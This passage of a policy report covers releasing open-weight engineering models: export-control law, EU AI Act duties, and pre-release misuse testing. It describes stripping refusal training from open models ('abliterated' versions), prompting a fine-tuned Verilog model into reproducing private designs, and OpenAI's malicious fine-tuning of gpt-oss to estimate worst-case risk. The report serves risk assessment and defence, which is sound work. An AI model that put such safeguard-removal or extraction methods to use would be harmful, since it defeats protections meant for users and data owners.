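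A more specific worry is that people can remove a model's safety training. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse. Commey replies that safeguards still deter casual misusers, even if skilled ones can remove them. That is reasonable for a general chatbot, but it matters less for an engineering model, because anyone who wants an unguarded assistant can already download an abliterated one, often made from the same base model as the engineering one.

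Small size makes the problem worse by letting people with few resources misuse a model. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models take a lot of computing to run and alter. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. A small engineering model runs on a personal computer, so its publisher cannot count on computing requirements to limit misuse. It is sensible to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and to consider what the model can do without them.

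### Help for a weapons programme or an attack

Amodei warns that people could use very capable general models to carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. Alexander accepts that both are possible but still prefers to wait. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small disaster will come first and governments will then act quickly. He admits that this could fail if AI improves so fast that nobody attempts an attack in between.

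His argument has a bigger weakness for engineering models. A state weapons programme does not cause a small public disaster before a large one. If a model helped a government's engineers solve a machining or process-control problem a year early, nobody outside the programme would hear about it or know to restrict the next model. Waiting for evidence makes sense for a model whose misuse would show up in crime reports, but much less for one that would be misused in a secret laboratory.

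A state programme also employs trained engineers, who gain less from a small model than beginners do. Amodei's greatest fear is of authoritarian governments with powerful AI, but he considers open release irrelevant to it because the fear concerns models that those governments train themselves. General knowledge of process control does not give someone attacking infrastructure access to a particular plant or a record of how its owner configured it. A model trained on the owner's documents might reveal the configuration, which is a good reason to keep plant records out of any model intended for release.

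### Private designs in the training data

In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on public Verilog examples and 703 of their own private circuit modules. As a worst case, they prompted it with the instructions used in training and compared its circuits with the originals. In the worst configuration, 46.52% of the generated circuits closely resembled the private ones. Training on the private modules raised the share of circuits that passed at the first attempt by only 1.44 percentage points on average, and the best model passed only 15.61% of the time.

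The experiment assumed outsiders could only send prompts, so keeping a model on a server does not prevent this kind of leak. A host can at least log suspicious requests and filter answers, while someone with the weights can query the model indefinitely without anybody noticing.

Developers have tried to reduce the leakage. Wang and colleagues disguised the designs before training, which cut leakage by up to 13.84% but lowered pass rates by up to 10.81%. *CircuitGuard* (Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that finds the parts of the model's internal activity that respond most strongly to the private designs and damps them while the model runs. It reduced similarity to those designs by up to 80% with little loss of quality. This works well for a hosted model but does little for a published one, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the damping.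 The safer rule for open weights is to train only on designs that their owners would be willing to publish.

### Wrong designs in unskilled hands

Engineering models make many mistakes, and the dangerous ones are designs that run and look right but fail in use. Code that does not compile, like most of InCoder-32B's attempts at whole chip systems, is annoying but fairly safe, because the user sees the error at once.

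How much this matters depends on who checks the result. Chip companies simulate a circuit extensively before manufacturing it because a mistake in silicon is very expensive. A hobbyist who prints a bracket to hold a car seat may check nothing. Defenders of open release can fairly reply that hosted models also produce wrong designs for people who don't check them. But a host can correct its model for everyone at once, while published copies keep a fault until their owners replace them. As Tse and colleagues point out, a fault in a popular base model also spreads into everything built on it. These problems are seldom enough reason to withhold a model, but they oblige the publisher to state plainly which tasks the model gets wrong.

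### "The knowledge is already in textbooks"

Publishers of specialised models often rely on this argument, and it is partly right. If a team trains only on public manuals, its model contains little information that a determined reader couldn't find. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on one open textbook and no export-controlled data, and it was far less useful than the book.

But unlike a book, a good model can find the relevant page, apply it to the user's own case and explain why the first attempt failed. In the chip-tool experiments described earlier, training on the documentation raised the model's score far more than supplying the right document did. Those experiments tested only language models, so they aren't direct evidence about people, but they do suggest that having the text is different from being able to use it.

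Models also learn practical know-how that experts rarely write down in one place. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. On questions about hands-on biology and troubleshooting, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering questions is easier than doing the work, and results in biology may not carry over to engineering, but a model can give some troubleshooting help, which a textbook cannot.

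A publisher who says that a model makes engineers much more productive than their manuals do cannot easily also say that it gives a malicious user nothing beyond the manuals. Both claims can be true only if the harmful tasks differ from the useful ones in some way the publisher can identify, such as needing scarce materials or equipment that no model supplies. In that case, the argument for release rests on that scarcity, and the existence of the manuals adds very little to it.

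The argument that a model only provides information already available in books is strongest for expert users, who could have managed with the books, and weakest for beginners. It fails for a model trained on private documents. Measuring a given model's uplift over books and a search engine would settle whether the argument holds for that model.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Commey turns this argument into a calculation. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and members of each group find adequate substitutes at random times, at a constant rate λ per year. The probability that a given member still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. This is also the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release would add for the group at that point, because everyone else in the group would have found a substitute anyway. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95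 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, 0.70 for defenders, and near zero for opportunistic misusers, who have few other routes.

| Group | Rate per year | Added by release, at one year | Added by release, at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic misusers | About 0 | About 100% | About 100% |

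If the rates are right, withholding a language model delays defenders more than it delays the most capable adversaries, and mainly helps by keeping the model from casual misusers. Commey says clearly that the rates are assumptions nobody has measured. Commey's model also treats every substitute as either adequate or inadequate.

The near-zero rate for casual misusers is more doubtful than the other two. It makes sense if substitutes come from theft, private deals or a group's own training. But the argument that "someone else will publish it" is about a public release, which would reach casual misusers as quickly as anybody. If that prediction is correct, withholding only briefly delays access for every group, and publishing brings only a short-lived benefit. If it is wrong, publishing gives casual misusers something they would not otherwise have had. The choice therefore depends on how likely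 a rival release is and how soon it would come.

For large general models, the prediction is often accurate. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 already performed about as well on the biology test. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months, though that range comes from internal evaluations without a public breakdown by model. Both ranges describe models on which companies spend enormous sums to catch up with each other.

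In specialised engineering, whether someone else would publish an equivalent model anyway depends on the field. Researchers have already published the weights of 19 Verilog models, so another of similar quality would add almost no benefit or harm. In nuclear engineering, the published precedents are a classifier and a very weak text generator, and it is not obvious who else would publish a model. Where the training data is private, only someone with similar records could publish an equivalent.

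The argument also gets weaker each time people use it, because every publisher can point to the next publisher. A team that relies on it should name the substitute, show its score on the same tests in the same field, and say who can already get it. If the substitute does not exist yet, the team should give a date by which it expects one and explain what would be lost by waiting until then.

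## Checking what the law allows before release

When a team posts weights on a model hub, people in almost every country can download them the same day, so export law can apply to the upload in addition to AI law. The team should check its training data first, because it cannot reliably remove a document from a trained model and may have to retrain without it. Next it should check whether any government controls the weights themselves, and then what AI law requires of the publisher. US policy on exporting models changed in June 2026 and again in November, so a check done that spring is out of date.

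### Controlled data in the training set

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the US State Department administers, control weapons and other military equipment, along with related "technical data". National Law Review's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) summarises technical data as information required to design, make, operate, test, repair or modify a listed military item. A drawing of a missile fin qualifies, and the maintenance manual for a military radar can too. ITAR's definition excludes engineering principles that universities commonly teach.

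Most chip-design technology falls under a second set of US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Cadence, the maker of Maestro, admitted 61 violations of these rules in July 2025. It had supplied design software, hardware and chip-design items to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. Cadence's penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

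Nuclear engineering has its own US rules, which the Department of Energy administers under Title 10, Part 810 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover nuclear technology and American help with foreign nuclear work, such as designing reactors or making fuel. Engineers can share most of this technology with countries on an approved list as long as they report it. For other countries, and for the most sensitive subjects such as uranium enrichment, they need the department's specific authorisation.

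EU Regulation 2021/821 controls dual-use items, and national authorities issue the licences. Its definition of an export includes making listed technology available electronically to people outside the EU, which fits an upload to a model hub fairly well. The US rules also apply to American technology abroad, so a German team that fine-tunes a model on an American supplier's controlled drawings may have to comply with both.

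All four have exclusions for public information and for research, but the exclusions differ in ways that matter for a release:

| Rules | Public information that falls outside | Research that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| ITAR | Published information; a general public release counts only after government approval | Basic and applied research at accredited US universities, if researchers ordinarily publish the results |
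| EAR | Unclassified technology or software that anyone can get and pass on, with a few exceptions | Research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish |
| 10 CFR Part 810 | Publicly available information and technology | Results of fundamental research |
| EU dual-use regulation | Technology already available without limits on passing it on | Basic scientific research with no specific practical aim |

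Controlled material is most likely to come from a company's own archive. A valve maker that has supplied the navy for 30 years may keep naval drawings in the same folders as civilian ones, possibly without labels a script can find. Public sources cause fewer problems, though web scraping can pick up leaked documents. US defence documents often carry a distribution statement that limits who may receive them, so searching the text for those statements and for export-control notices is an easy first filter. A team with enough staff could follow the more thorough review that the Department of Energy did of material for Genesis-Science-1.

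A team can also break the law before it releases anything. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) explains that showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. A team could therefore commit a violation by giving controlled drawings to a foreign contractor to label, or by keeping them in a data store that a foreign colleague can open. In February 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle 199 alleged ITAR violations. The State Department alleged, among other things, that foreign employees and contractors had downloaded technical data from a digital repository more than 100 times.

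### Whether control passes from the data to the weights

No agency has published a general rule on whether a model trained on controlled documents is itself controlled. The argument for control rests on the definition of technical data, which depends on the substance of the information, not its file format. If someone can prompt the model into reproducing a controlled drawing, the weights contain that drawing in another form. The VeriLeaky experiment showed that models can reproduce private circuit designs when prompted. The National Law Review article makes a similar argument about military AI, saying that the files of a model built or adapted for a listed weapon may themselves be technical data.

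The argument against is that a model may have seen ten controlled pages among billions of tokens and be unable to reproduce any of them. Calling its weights technical data would then control information that nobody can extract. Judging weights by what the model can produce raises a different problem. An article in Just Security argues that leading models can probably already generate information that ITAR and the EAR control, and that lawmakers designed both sets of rules for discrete transfers. Under that test, some general models already on the hubs might be controlled too.

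Until an agency or a court settles this, it is safer to treat weights as being as restricted as the most restricted document in the training data. A team can test how much of that document it can extract from the model, but a failed extraction shows only that those prompts did not work. Teams that need certainty can ask the State Department to rule on whether an item falls under ITAR, or ask BIS to classify it under the EAR. Both take time, so the request is best made at the start of a project. Removing the doubtful documents before training is usually quicker.

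### What counts as published

The EAR do not cover technology or software that is already "published". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as unclassified material that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", including through libraries, open conferences and public websites. On a plain reading, weights that anyone can download and redistribute are also published, so the EAR no longer apply to them.

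A gated download may not qualify as published. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* describes a qualifying website as one the public can reach "with no access controls". A gate that admits everyone who clicks "accept" is arguably still open to the public, but one where the publisher reads each request and rejects some looks much less like publication. So do negotiated licences that forbid customers to pass the weights on. A publisher who adds a gate for safety may therefore bring the weights under export rules that would not have applied to an open upload. This matters little for most engineering models, because anything that BIS does not list falls into the category EAR99, which exporters can send to most countries without a licence. It would matter much more for a model that holds controlled chip technology.

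Two exceptions in the EAR concern engineering. The first is that published encryption software can remain controlled unless it meets extra conditions, so a chip team should review any encryption code in its training data separately. The second covers files that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group that had posted files for a 3D-printed pistol, to take them down. After years of litigation, control over most such files passed to the Commerce Department in 2020, when this exception was created. The exception plainly covers a finished file, but how it applies to a mechanical-design model that could write one on request is an open question. That uncertainty is a good reason to leave firearm files out of the training data.

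Sanctions law also still applies after publication. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence. Helping an engineer in a sanctioned country install a file is legally different from leaving it on a public page.

### Why unauthorised publication does not cure a breach

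ITAR's exclusion for public information does not cover controlled material that someone uploads without approval. The definition of public domain in *§ 120.34* of the Code of Federal Regulations includes general public release only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". An engineer who posts a controlled drawing without approval has exported it, and posting it does not make it public domain. The same reasoning applies to weights, if they are technical data.

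The law is less clear for a third party, such as a team that scrapes a leaked drawing from a public forum without knowing where it came from, then publishes a model trained on it. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed new definitions, including wording that would have expressly kept material released without authorisation out of the public domain, but the department did not adopt that wording. The approval condition remains, but it is unsettled how far it applies to someone who innocently repeats what others leaked. A team that learns that a document was leaked should stop using it, because the team can no longer plead ignorance.

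The EAR do not generally require approval before publication, so a company can ordinarily publish dual-use technology that it owns, and the technology is then no longer subject to the EAR. But if the company sent the same technology to a restricted customer in March without the required licence and published it in June, the March export is still a violation.

European practice is closer to ITAR than to the EAR, because the EU exclusion covers technology that already "has been made available". In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on bird flu. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that the exclusions for public information and basic research did not apply. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the exclusions applied. A European team with controlled technology in its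 model should therefore ask its national authority before uploading it.

### The exclusion for research

The EAR also exclude technology and software that come out of fundamental research. The Code of Federal Regulations section *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) sets two main conditions. Researchers in the field must ordinarily publish such results, and those doing the work must have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group that fine-tunes a Verilog model on public code and plans to post the weights easily meets both conditions.

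The fundamental research exclusion covers only what researchers produce. If a chip company lends the group controlled designs, those designs stay controlled, and foreign students on the project may need a licence to see them. The exclusion still applies if sponsors briefly review the results before publication to protect patents or catch their own confidential information, but not if a sponsor has a general right to veto the release.

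Weights can also become subject to the EAR once researchers decide to keep them restricted or proprietary, and the rules can then cover emailing the file to a colleague abroad. This may apply to some of the 15 Verilog models whose makers kept the weights. A team that delays publication to test for misuse still intends to publish, so it has a good argument that the exclusion applies during the delay. It should write down that intention and a planned date.

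Other research exclusions are narrower. The ITAR exclusion covers only research at accredited universities in the United States, which leaves out companies and foreign universities. The EU exclusion covers work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles. Fine-tuning a model to write better circuits has a practical purpose, so a European team would do better to rely on its training data already being public.

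### US controls on the weights themselves

The United States has had one general rule that specifically covered model weights, and it never enforced it. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the framework usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new control category, 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), about double what the most advanced models of the day had used. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with an exemption for companies from a list of close allies.

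The controlled category did not include open-weight models. A closed model was also exempt if its training had used less computing than it would take to match the best open model. A closed model made from an open one was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy, includes a clause that nothing in the conditions for data centres prevents anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code. Even at full strength, the rule would not have covered specialised engineering models, since training a typical 7-billion-weight base model takes less than a hundredth of the threshold.

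BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for 18 months while BIS declined to enforce it, so some guides written in that period still list category 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the category is gone. The new rule is mostly about chips and the data centres that rent them out. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it.

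The government can still restrict particular models even though it removed the category. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a private letter saying that the company needed an export licence, which led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a provision on items that may reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered foreigners of every nationality, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

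Mayer Brown considers several parts of the Commerce Department's letter new. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated access to a hosted model as an export, although three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had led industry to believe that remote use of software was not one. It did not name the controlled items that the models were supposedly needed to develop or produce, although the definition of "technology" seems to require this. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

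A second letter, on 26 June, allowed Mythos 5 to go to selected partners. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. An engineering developer therefore cannot find out from the regulations whether such a letter is coming. The risk of receiving one is probably low for a small model. The government acted after learning of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. A model unusually good at attacking industrial control systems might raise the same concern.

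The timing of a letter would matter because the military-intelligence provision applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published technology is not. A letter that arrived before the upload could stop a release, but one that arrived afterwards would face the untested argument that publication had already put the weights outside the rules. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if the government applies them at the right points.

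It is also unsettled whether model weights are speech. If they are, the First Amendment would limit the government's power to require a licence before anyone publishes them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the answer is unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. A small developer would be unwise to plan a release that depends on winning a First Amendment case.

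### China's draft list

Many engineering models are built on Chinese base models, so Chinese export law matters to teams in other countries. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

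An engineer in Europe who fine-tunes a version of Qwen that is already on the model hubs should therefore see no change. Chinese teams are more exposed. The group behind InCoder-32B, for example, might need a simplified licence for its next open release if the final list covers its technology, though the draft is not fully clear about which specialised models count as restricted. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. A team planning around a future Chinese base model should have an alternative.

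### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the AI law most likely to apply to a small publisher, because it covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including by offering it for download, wherever they live. The Act's duties for models fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

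A provider has four basic duties:

1. keep technical documentation for the regulators;
2. give companies that build on the model the information they need;
3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of open models are exempt from the first two obligations if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must not charge for it. Research-only licences do not qualify, and neither would the negotiated licences that some makers offer for their larger models.

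The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights. The Commission can designate smaller models too, but it is unlikely to designate a specialised engineering model.

It can be hard to decide whether an engineering model is general-purpose. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, unless it can actually do only a narrow set of tasks. InCoder-32B, trained from scratch, would pass that threshold after about 520 billion tokens. It also writes ordinary software, so it would be hard to call it narrow. The exception would more plausibly cover a model that produced only Verilog, but the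 guidelines do not define exactly what counts as narrow.

### When fine-tuning makes a new provider

Most engineering teams modify somebody else's model. The Commission's guidelines treat such a team as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As an indicator, they use whether the modification took more than one third of the original model's training compute. A team above that threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

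A common approximation is enough to check this:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. Computing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula applies to models that use every weight for every token. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, and for those the weight count should include only the part in use.

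Training a base model with 7 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens takes 6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.6 × 10^23, operations. If an engineering team then trains it further with three passes over 100 million tokens of its own documents, those 300 million tokens take 6 × 7 billion × 300 million, or about 1.3 × 10^19, operations. That is about 0.002% of the operations used to train the base model.

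| Extra training on the 7-billion-weight base | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes over 100 million tokens | 300 million | 1.3 × 10^19 | 0.002% |
| One pass over 10 billion tokens | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.06% |
| The Commission's one-third line | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10^23 | 33% |

The team could do 20,000 times as much training before reaching the threshold. Nvidia's continued pretraining of Llama 2 was a much larger effort, but it used about 1.4% of the original processor time and would still have been far below the threshold. Using a bigger model to write training examples adds little computation. Generation needs only two operations per weight for each token, so generating 100 million tokens with a 671-billion-weight model takes at most about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, which is under 0.02% of the computation used to train the base model.

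If the base model's developer has not disclosed how much computation it used for training and nobody can estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose base model, the threshold is one third of 10^23 operations, which a 7-billion-weight model would reach after training on roughly 800 billion tokens. Few engineering fields have that much text. A team should keep its calculation with the release papers, since it takes ten minutes and a regulator would ask for it first.

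The one-third threshold is convenient, but it measures computing, which can be a poor guide to how much the model changed. In the ChipLingo experiments, a modest amount of training more than doubled the score on chip-tool questions. Merging two models takes almost no computing and can still produce a model with different abilities. The Commission presents the figure as indicative, its guidelines do not bind the courts, and it can revise them. The legal test remains whether the change to the model is significant, so using a small share of computing is strong evidence that the team is not a provider but does not guarantee it.

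Other duties still apply to models below the line. The developer of the base model remains its provider. But if that developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market can count as the provider instead under the guidelines. The Act also imposes strict duties for "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties fall mainly on whoever builds and sells the system, but a publisher of a process-control model should still expect such companies to ask how it trained and tested the model.

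### Government testing in the United States

The United States has no equivalent general duty for small open models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, Reuters reported in *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the discussions. A longer Reuters report the same day said the White House had discussed the unpublished testing rules with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

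The exemption covers both Chinese and American open models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This was a setback for Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said at a conference that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, but other officials have considered restricting open-weight models. Five Democratic senators have also asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing of the most advanced American models. The policy could therefore change with little warning, especially since the framework behind it may never become public.

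The decision changes little for an engineering team. The programme was meant for models with advanced hacking abilities, and an 8-billion-weight model for chip tools would hardly have qualified. Government evaluators have studied some prominent open models after release, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, mainly to see how far they trail the best American systems. The August decision also doesn't clear a model under export law, since a model that isn't subject to safety testing can still contain data that ITAR controls. The publisher, or someone it hires, will have to do any misuse testing of a specialised engineering model before release.

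## Testing for misuse before release

A misuse test estimates how much a model would help someone do harm once its weights are public. Nobody can recall the weights, so the test has to cover the model as published and also what other people could turn it into. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the harm and the kind of person who might cause it.
2. Choose what to compare the model with.
3. Test the model as published.
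4. Test it again after the further training that a capable misuser might do.
5. Ask outside experts to review the method and the results while there is still time to change them.

Large AI companies worked out most of the steps for misuse testing on general models, mainly for biology and hacking. An engineering team can follow the same steps with a much smaller budget, partly because its model is small.

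### Naming the harm and the actor

"Misuse" is too vague to test for. A team that has fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to write programs for milling machines might write down that the model could let a workshop with no experienced machinist make counterfeit aircraft brackets good enough to sell. This description suggests what to measure because it includes an act, a missing skill and somebody who lacks the skill. A team with a model trained on chip-tool manuals may ask several people in the field and still be unable to describe a misuse this specifically. It can then record that it asked and do a much shorter test.

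The same model helps some people far more than others. James Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found undefined terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". At least three of the policies, including Nvidia's, describe no actor. His taxonomy, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, replaces these labels with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The last column below applies it to the imaginary bracket workshop.

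| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Counterfeit workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Advances the field | 2 of 5: runs its own models |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | 2 of 5: can follow a procedure |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution of 100 or more | 2 of 5: a few people, informal leader |
| Equipment and facilities | What anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities | 3 of 4: owns its machines |
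| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 2 of 5: up to $50,000 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5: one to six months |

The test should fit the profile. This workshop owns its machines and has months to spend, so it can scrap nine bad brackets and sell the tenth. The team should therefore count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Zhang gives two other examples. A lone graduate researcher with relevant training and several months mostly needs help with planning, so the test should use planning tasks. A five-person criminal group has more money but knows little about its target and has only days to act, so it needs the model to fill gaps in its knowledge.

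Most people who might misuse a model cannot retrain it, but Tse and colleagues point out that they can download a version from which a skilled team has already removed the safeguards. So the worst-case test matters even when the actor in the profile has little skill with AI.

### Choosing the comparison

A score means little until the team compares it with something. Suppose the milling model solves 44% of a set of test tasks. With invented but plausible scores for the alternatives, the same result gives three different answers:

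| Compared with | Score | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 30% | +14 points | What the team's own training added |
| The best model anyone can already download | 46% | −2 points | What publication adds for a misuser today |
| Trainees with handbooks and a search engine | 15% | +29 points | How far AI has changed what a beginner can do |

A team that wants to publish will be tempted to report only the middle row. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but says developers must define the baseline. It advises against including rivals' expected future models in that baseline, because each developer could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that others will do the same. The comparison should use a model that people can download on the day of the test.

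Researchers who had proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk had to explain to critics on AI Snake Oil that "marginal" means additional, not small.

The test tasks can usually be harmless proxies that need the same skill as the harmful act. For example, machining a legitimate part to aircraft tolerances is a reasonable proxy for machining a counterfeit one. Every model should get the same tools and the same number of attempts. The team should keep the tasks off the public web, since later models might train on them. The tasks should also contain no controlled technical data, especially if a foreign reviewer will see them.

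### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of open models used to estimate harm mostly by reporting how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests the wrong model, because a determined misuser will retrain it. They worked at OpenAI, which was about to release its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In their method, malicious fine-tuning, the developer retrains the model as a misuser would before releasing it.

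The team imagined an adversary with expert staff, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. It then made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests, were trained further on biology with access to a web browser, or were trained further on hacking exercises.

OpenAI compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own o3, which was available only as a hosted service. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reasoned that if the worst-case gpt-oss stayed below o3, it would be below "High" too.

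The results below combine the study with the model card that OpenAI published for gpt-oss.

| Test | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 20% | Above the experts; tied with the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
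| Finding errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3; clearly above the other open models |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Not measured | Three points below o3 |
| Break-ins to five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, like every other model |

The published version of gpt-oss scored 0% on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. A team that tested only that version would have recorded no ability in a model that could beat the experts. The model had never refused hacking tasks, so refusals weren't hiding any ability there, and further training improved its scores only slightly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional exercises. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws at leisure, but would probably deter an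 intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Engineering models may well resemble the hacking case in one respect. The model rarely refuses questions about tolerances or valve timing because they seldom look harmful, so a version that never refuses may score about the same. Training on more engineering data could matter much more.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. It did not retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them, which strengthens the conclusion. However, OpenAI's training sets were small and its tools simple, so a better-equipped adversary might get more out of the model than it did.

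The result also depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found the worst-case version about three to five points ahead of it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI then judged that open models had caught up. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the standard for comparison keeps changing under this approach. An engineering team should at least repeat the comparison in the week it publishes its model, and give the date and version of every model it used.

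### What the outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess the method: METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) says it made 17 of the recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

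The review improved the study. METR asked for extra checks on the test of published laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overstated scores, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test, which made the worst case more severe.

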